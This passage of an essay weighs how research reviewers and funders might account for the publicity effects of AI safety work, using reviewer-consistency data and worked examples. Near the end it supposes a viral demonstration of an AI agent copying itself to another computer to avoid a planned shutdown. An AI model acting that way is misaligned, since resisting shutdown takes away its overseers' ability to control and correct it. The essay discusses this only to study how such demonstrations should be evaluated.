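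Medians also hide the people who matter most. Suppose one of the 70 capabilities researchers is as productive as 50 median ones. The group then counts as 119 median researchers, and the well-publicised demonstration does net harm even at a rate of 10. One exceptional safety researcher could make the net effect positive again.

Kidd wrote in May 2023, and the rate should be lower if a larger share of capabilities researchers now work on systems that could become dangerous. The rate also leaves out money and laws, either of which could easily outweigh a few dozen careers.

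### What if other people adjust?

These calculations assume that everyone else carries on as before. The equilibrium argument of 2026 is that this assumption is wrong, because companies and governments may do less for safety if someone else does the work or if warning signs become rarer.

Suppose publicity for a paper persuades donors to give $10 million to safety research that AI companies would find useful. The companies respond by moving $8 million from their own safety budgets to capabilities. Safety research gains $2 million, and capabilities research gains $8 million. If a safety dollar does five times as much good as a capabilities dollar does harm, the publicity is slightly beneficial, since 5 × 2 is more than 8. If it does only three times as much, the publicity is harmful. Someone who ignored the companies' response would record a $10 million gain for safety research.

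By this argument, work that prevents small incidents may do slight harm while AI systems are still too weak to take over, because those incidents could alert governments in time to agree on a treaty. Demonstrations of misalignment could then both help and harm, since they make people more aware of the risk but also help companies find faults before those faults cause a public incident.

Relying on incidents is risky because an incident might hurt people, or governments might respond badly or not at all. Even on this argument, adjustment can be late and uneven. The argument also stops applying once AI systems can take over, since a failure at that point might leave nobody able to respond.

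Other people's responses don't have to cancel the whole effect. If safety advocates spend more on persuading politicians, AI companies will probably spend more on lobbying, but that costs them money and the public may trust them less. Research on how to verify a treaty hardly affects the number of incidents, so a fall in public concern is unlikely to offset it. For most safety results, the reviewer would need to know how large the responses are, and the equilibrium argument doesn't include an estimate.

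### One-sided accounting

One-sided accounting is the error of counting the benefits of attention but not its harms, or the reverse. A laboratory makes this error if it credits a paper with inspiring doctoral students and a question in Congress but dismisses any effect on investment as outside its control. A critic makes it if she blames the same paper for part of the AI boom but ignores the students and the question in Congress. Habryka made a similar complaint about the inconsistent defence of RLHF.

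A reviewer who considers both benefits and harms can still favour one by demanding better evidence for the other. If a single politician's question is enough to establish a benefit, but only a statistically significant rise in investment can establish a harm, the harm will nearly always be recorded as zero. Investment data are too noisy to reveal most such effects, so the reviewer should record the harm as unknown.

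Measuring the effects on safety and capabilities against different baselines can make a helpful paper look harmful. Suppose a paper attracts 12 people to safety and 40 to capabilities, compared with a world in which nobody published the finding. But a rival was about to publish it, and compared with a world in which the rival did, the paper attracted only 3 extra people to safety and 10 to capabilities. If one person joining safety offsets five joining capabilities, the paper helped by either baseline, but combining the 3 from the second with the 40 from the first makes it look harmful.

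| Baseline for the benefits | Baseline for the costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | Nobody publishes | 60 − 40 = +20 |
| Rival publishes | Rival publishes | 15 − 10 = +5 |
| Nobody publishes | Rival publishes | 60 − 10 = +50 |
| Rival publishes | Nobody publishes | 15 − 40 = −25 |

A reviewer who uses the same baseline to measure benefits and harms will find a modest benefit with either one. By mixing baselines, the paper's authors could claim ten times the benefit they are entitled to when a rival was ready to publish, and a critic could report a substantial harm.

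## Whether reviewers should score attention effects, and how

A reviewer who measures benefits and harms against the same baseline still has to decide what to do with the answer. She could subtract it from the paper's score, note it without scoring it, or leave it out.

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the x-risk (existential risk) sheet, that comes close to what she needs. Researchers fill it in for their own papers. It has seven questions that need written answers and eight checkboxes, but no total score. In item 3, researchers list the ways their work reduces risk indirectly, for example by improving safety culture. In item 10, they name a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks".

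An attention effect could go under item 3 if a paper persuades other researchers to take a danger seriously, or under item 10 if it draws investment into AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the sheet for five published papers. The table shows the indirect benefits that depend on other people's attitudes and the full range of drawbacks.

| Paper | Benefits through other people's attitudes (item 3) | Costs (item 10) |
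|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it | Safety culture, through "field-building" | Other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models |
| Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games that track whether an agent behaves morally | Safety culture | The team made it faster to generate text with GPT-2 |
| Outlier Exposure, a method for spotting unusual inputs | None | It could strengthen totalitarian governments, or lead to better ways of choosing training data |
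| Neural Cleanse, a method for finding hidden triggers in a model | Safety culture, through new ideas for others to build on | Militaries might trust AI more |
| *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a mathematical paper | Safety culture and agreement that power-seeking matters | "N/A" |

Four of the five sheets list a benefit that depends on other people noticing the work, and none lists attention as a downside. The Neural Cleanse sheet comes closest, but the militaries it mentions would trust AI more because the tool worked, not because they had read about it. The last sheet is the most one-sided because it credits the paper with persuading researchers that advanced AI may seek power, but omits the possibility that the same message could make AI look more impressive to someone else.

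The omission may not matter much for these papers, which were written for specialists, but it would matter for a demonstration that millions of people saw. Item 10 is broad enough to include attention, so a conference or funder could fix the problem by adding attention to the guidance as an example.

### Does the worry prove too much?

One argument for leaving the harms of attention out of reviewers' scores is that they would count against almost everything. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside seem to have been the first to state it clearly, in a 2022 series of forum posts about practical safety research. Hendrycks repeated it in an exchange with Christiano after ChatGPT came out.

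Hendrycks and Woodside began by conceding that even work that improves only safety could speed up AI a little, because companies are more likely to deploy a system they consider safe. They thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. They also said that worrying about every possible acceleration "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also lead to a plainly wrong conclusion. If any acceleration were enough to condemn a piece of work, we would also have to condemn all public discussion of existential risk, because discussion draws attention to AI and attention may draw investment. They accepted that this might happen, but didn't think it was a good reason to abandon safety research or to let only a select few know about it.

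This is a strong objection to a rule that forbids any acceleration, but not to a rule that weighs acceleration against benefits. Christiano suggested a rule of the second kind in the exchange with Hendrycks:

Value = safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines

In Christiano's formula, X is the rate at which safety progress trades off against capabilities progress. He thought ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress were better than one unit of safety progress with none. A reviewer who used the formula could count attention as a harm and still approve of most public discussion of AI risk.

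Hendrycks had argued earlier in the exchange that improving the balance between safety and capabilities is the right goal, but not the best rule for everyday decisions. Researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, have reasons to think well of it, and face pressure from competitors. He therefore wanted them to aim for minimal effects on general capabilities, which they can measure. He told Christiano that he left out other harms partly because they are harder to measure and partly because he considered general capabilities a dominant factor in AI development. The difficulty of measurement justifies leaving attention out of a routine laboratory test, but it doesn't show that attention has little effect.

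*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from the time of the debate over GPT-2, reported a rough consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. The best argument for this view was that someone else would probably do the same work within six months. The writer mostly agreed, but suspected that motivated reasoning and groupthink might explain the consensus, and proposed that a few people spend up to two years working out proper guidelines. The post also suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might publish some ideas even if they could advance capabilities, because the attention from a "hit publication" would make machine learning researchers take safety more seriously.

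The "proves too much" argument also relies on the effect being small, but an effect can be small on average and large in a few cases. Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. His guess was about the research itself, but the same arithmetic applies to publicity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publicity for 1,000 safety papers speeds up AI by 1 per cent in total. The average paper's effect is 0.001 per cent. If one viral demonstration causes half of the total, its effect is 0.5 per cent, 500 times the average.

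Hendrycks and Woodside have good reason to accept this reply, because they argue in the same post that a small amount of research produces most of the value. If a few projects can do most of the good, a few may also draw most of the attention. A reviewer can reasonably skip the question for an ordinary paper, but a small average effect doesn't justify skipping it when a paper has reached millions of people or its authors are planning a campaign to reach that many.

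### Four ways to treat attention

A conference, laboratory or funder has four main options:

1. Leave attention out of the review.
2. Describe the likely effect without scoring it.
3. Score only the authors' publicity choices.
4. Assess attention for a whole research programme instead of for each result.

Leaving attention effects out of the score is the easiest option, and it is fair as long as reviewers leave out the benefits as well as the harms. But the benefits are hard to leave out. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) considers a similar proposal, to remove all claims about social benefits from machine learning papers, and concludes that it wouldn't work because readers would assume the benefits anyway. Reviewers might likewise give a paper extra credit for importance because many people are talking about it. An instruction to ignore attention should therefore specify that "raises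 awareness" doesn't count in a paper's favour.

If reviewers describe attention effects without scoring them, they preserve what they know and let someone else decide how much it matters. A funder who thinks faster AI progress is very dangerous can give those effects more weight than one who doesn't. But people may not give much thought to a description that has no consequences.

The case for scoring publicity choices is that authors control them. Christiano argued that critics of ChatGPT should object to laboratories deliberately creating hype, not to safety research that makes products more useful. He cited Anthropic as an example of good behaviour, saying it had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He was less sure about OpenAI's intentions, but thought hype was likely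 enough that the company evidently hadn't worried much about it.

Scoring publicity doesn't suit every reviewer. Authors usually submit to large machine learning conferences anonymously, and most of the publicity comes later, so a conference reviewer rarely has a press release to score. But a laboratory's publication committee can ask to see the draft release, and a funder can look at how a team publicized the work from its last grant.

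Assessing a whole programme can capture combined effects that reviews of individual results miss. In the earlier example of ten similar demonstrations, a reviewer who assessed them one at a time would find a small effect each time and miss most of the $24 billion they attracted together. The x-risk sheets already allow some assessment at this level, since researchers can answer two of the overview questions for a "line of work" instead of a single paper.

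Assessing a whole programme instead of a single paper doesn't make the effect much easier to measure. If ten papers each attracted $1 billion in six months, the $10 billion total would still be well below the $44 billion that the test on monthly investment data could reliably detect. A programme-level assessment can also miss one reckless team among nine careful ones, so a funder who uses it should still look at each team's publicity choices.

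### How often reviewers agree

If reviewers score attention, their scores should depend more on the paper than on who reviewed it. No conference seems to have tested this for attention, but NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently reviewers judge papers in general.

In 2014, the conference's organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (25.9 per cent) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

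*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. They agreed much less often about which papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights", and about which raised ethical concerns.

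| Decision in 2021 | Papers chosen by one committee | Papers chosen by the other | Chosen by both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 206 | 195 | 99 | 46 |
| Highlight as a talk or spotlight | 29 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Flag for ethics review | 23 | 22 | 3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are more relevant to attention than the first. The organisers chose papers to highlight partly by how interesting they would be to a broad audience, which is about as close as a conference gets to predicting attention. Ethics flags were meant to identify possible harms. In both cases the two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but a paper highlighted or flagged by one had only about a one in eight chance of being highlighted or flagged by the other.

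Attention effects are most likely to matter for the rare result that becomes highly visible, but these results are hard to score. Before publication, reviewers would have to pick them out of thousands, and reviewers agree least about the top papers. After a paper goes viral, reviewers no longer have to predict its visibility, but it's still uncertain how much effect the attention had.

Authors aren't obviously better judges of their papers than reviewers are. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors who submitted papers in 2021. The median author expected a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26 per cent. Co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better around a third of the time.

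More recent work suggests these results are still a fair guide. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Its simulation for 2021 produced about the same level of disagreement as the NeurIPS experiment that year. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) treats the two NeurIPS experiments as the starting point for redesigning conference review.

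In an experiment modelled on those at NeurIPS, *APRES* (2026) found that language models' reviews could be significantly more consistent than people's. Models from different families agreed less reliably, and some pairs did worse than random selection.

More consistent reviews wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They also checked whether the 2014 scores had predicted influence. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it could easily have been zero. Scores did predict citations among the rejected papers that they could trace to other venues. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at recognizing strong ones.

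Citations mostly come from other researchers, whose interests reviewers ought to understand. Reviewers have much less reason to know what would make a fund manager buy shares.

### What happened when conferences asked about impact

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms to society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers passed flagged papers to ethics advisers if the technical reviews were strong. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

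*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance for these statements as limited, and notes that authors of theoretical papers could say that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Abuhamad (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about the requirement to write them and observed that researchers might not be the only people responsible for ethical research. This is especially true of attention, since press officers and journalists often decide how many people hear about a paper.

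The separate statement was required for one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the organisers replaced it with a checklist in 2021, partly because authors wanted more guidance. One item was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society.

The current version of that checklist, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), gives examples of harms such as disinformation, surveillance, unfair treatment of particular groups, and threats to privacy and security, but doesn't mention attention to AI. An author who followed the examples closely could complete the checklist for a viral demonstration without considering whether it might bring more money into AI.

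Some conferences make it even easier to avoid the question. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) includes a conference's instructions for impact statements, which let authors in many cases use a ready-made sentence saying that the work may have many consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. The instructions encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, but a busy author can meet the requirement by copying the sentence.

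*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the review form for ICML 2026, a third large machine learning conference. The form includes a question about societal impact, with instructions to reward authors for being candid about it. This is sensible for a written description, but it would be hard to combine with a score that deducts points for attention, because authors who described the effect most honestly would be giving reviewers the evidence to mark them down.

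### How authors would respond to a score

Authors could easily game a score that depended on how many people noticed a paper. They might delay releasing a video until the review was over, or ask a friend with a large following to promote the paper so that the interest looked spontaneous. A rival could also promote a competitor's paper to make its attention score worse.

Scoring publicity choices leaves fewer opportunities of this kind, but authors could still hide what they had planned. Asking them whether they intended to create hype would mostly reward those willing to deny it. The reviewer should therefore score things she can check, such as whether the press release describes the experiment accurately.

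Penalizing attention would give researchers a reason to write badly. Suppose two teams make the same discovery. One writes a clear summary that 200,000 people read, while the other writes a paper so hard to follow that only 2,000 people finish it. If reviewers deduct points in proportion to reach, the first team loses a hundred times as many points as the second. But the clear summary may be the only version that a member of parliament, or a safety engineer in a different speciality, can understand.

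Reviewers who want to discourage hype without discouraging clarity should mark down exaggeration. They can check whether a headline claims more than the experiment showed, and whether the authors said how artificial the test was. They shouldn't deduct points for a large audience if the team told it the truth in plain language.

A penalty on attention would also fall more heavily on famous laboratories, whose papers usually get more coverage, even when those papers were no more sensational than anyone else's. To predict coverage, reviewers would need to know who wrote the paper, which anonymous review is designed to hide. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a controlled experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured papers by famous authors and prestigious institutions. A conference that revealed names in order to score attention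 might therefore give famous laboratories an advantage on quality and a disadvantage on attention, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### Why any score should have a low weight

Even reviewers with no bias can have such large errors that their scores should hardly count. Suppose the true attention effects of different results vary with a standard deviation of 1, on some convenient scale, and a reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 5. (These numbers are invented too.) Her errors average out to zero over many papers, so she is unbiased. If effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the share of her score that should count is:

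True variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 1² ÷ (1² + 5²) = 1/26 ≈ 4%

If the average effect is zero and she gives a paper −10, the best estimate of its true effect is about −0.4, because a score of −10 is far more likely to come from a large error than from an effect ten standard deviations below the average. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, moves an unreliable score towards the average.

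Reviewers' scores for overall quality deserve more trust. After Cortes and Lawrence adjusted for how harsh or generous each reviewer generally was, the part of the scores that reviewers shared had a variance of 1.28 and the part specific to each reviewer had a variance of 1.27. The shared part therefore made up about 50 per cent of the total variance (1.28 ÷ 2.55).

Giving attention too much weight can do more damage than leaving it out. Suppose a paper's true value is its quality plus its attention effect, and the two are independent and have equal variance. Suppose also that reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 5 for attention.

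| How the reviewer calculates the total | Correlation with the paper's true value |
|---|---|
| Quality score only | 0.50 |
| Quality score plus attention score, equally weighted | 0.27 |
| 50% of the quality score plus 4% of the attention score | 0.52 |

Attention is half of what matters in this example, yet ignoring it barely lowers the correlation. Counting the attention score in full nearly halves the correlation, because the reviewer's errors about attention obscure what she knows about quality.

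Adding reviewers would help if they made independent mistakes. The weight their average score should get would then rise from 4 per cent with one reviewer to 11 per cent with three and 50 per cent with 25. But reviewers read the same newspapers and hear the same stories about ChatGPT, so they probably share some mistakes. If 20 of the 25 units of error variance come from shared mistakes, even a very large panel's average score should get a weight of only about 5 per cent.

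Reviewers who share mistakes would also appear reliable. With those numbers, any two reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.81, higher than the 0.59 between the two committees' average scores at NeurIPS in 2021. A funder who checked only whether her reviewers agreed would conclude that they were very good at judging attention.

The 4 per cent figure doesn't correct for bias, such as a tendency to blame famous laboratories. It also holds only if extreme effects are extremely rare. If one result in a hundred had a true effect of −50 and the others varied as before, the formula would shrink a score of −48 to about −1.8, even though the paper would almost certainly be one of the rare ones with a true effect of −50. Reviewers who shrank every score by the same factor would then excuse exactly the results discussed in the reply to "proves too much".

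A reviewer's errors probably grow with the size of the effect. Habryka and Christiano both knew a great deal about ChatGPT, but their estimates of its effect on timelines ranged from 1 to 16 weeks. A very visible result therefore deserves a closer look and a written explanation, but a large effect doesn't by itself make a numerical score trustworthy.

### A record for one viral demonstration

Reviewers should leave attention out of their assessments of most papers. For the few that are very visible, or that their authors plan to promote heavily, the reviewer should describe the attention effect without scoring it, and score the publicity choices separately if she can see them. Funders are best placed to assess whole programmes, because they can decide how many similar projects to support.

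Suppose a small non-profit team shows an AI agent copying itself to another computer after reading that its operators plan to shut it down. The team posts a paper online in March, and in April it releases a video, which goes viral. A year later, a funder asks a reviewer to assess the work.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | The April video and press release. The finding was already public. |
| Comparison | The same paper with no video or press release, over the following 12 months |
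| Audience | 6 million views; 70 news articles, including 12 in the business press |
| Replaceability | High. Another team released a similar video ten weeks later and had been working on it since February. |
| Range | $0–300 million of extra AI investment, much of which the second video might have drawn in anyway |
| Sign | Unknown. Two parliamentary committees asked for briefings, and 25 applicants to safety programmes mentioned the video. The reviewer found no investor who mentioned it. |
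| Publicity choices | 3 out of 5. The video's title was "AI escapes from the lab", although the researchers had given the agent the password to the second computer. The press release explained this, and the team changed the title after two days. |
| When to abstain | Give no score for the attention effect unless new evidence settles its sign. |

The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. The reviewer assumed that each article in the business press had 50,000 readers, or 600,000 in total, and that one in 10,000 readers invested an extra $5 million each. That makes 60 investors and $300 million. If only one in 100,000 did so, the total would be $30 million, and she has no evidence for preferring either figure. She included the range to show the funder how uncertain the estimate was.

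She left the attention score blank because nothing she found made it clearly more likely that the video had done more good than harm, or the reverse. She should also leave it blank if she can't say what the comparison is, or if the only evidence is that many people watched. A blank is different from a zero, which the funder could mistake for a finding that the video had no effect.

The score for publicity choices doesn't depend on any of these guesses. The team knew about the password when it chose the title, and would have deserved the same 3 out of 5 even if only 600 people had watched. The funder can act on this score now, for example by requiring the team, as a condition of its next grant, to describe such help in the title or opening seconds of any video.
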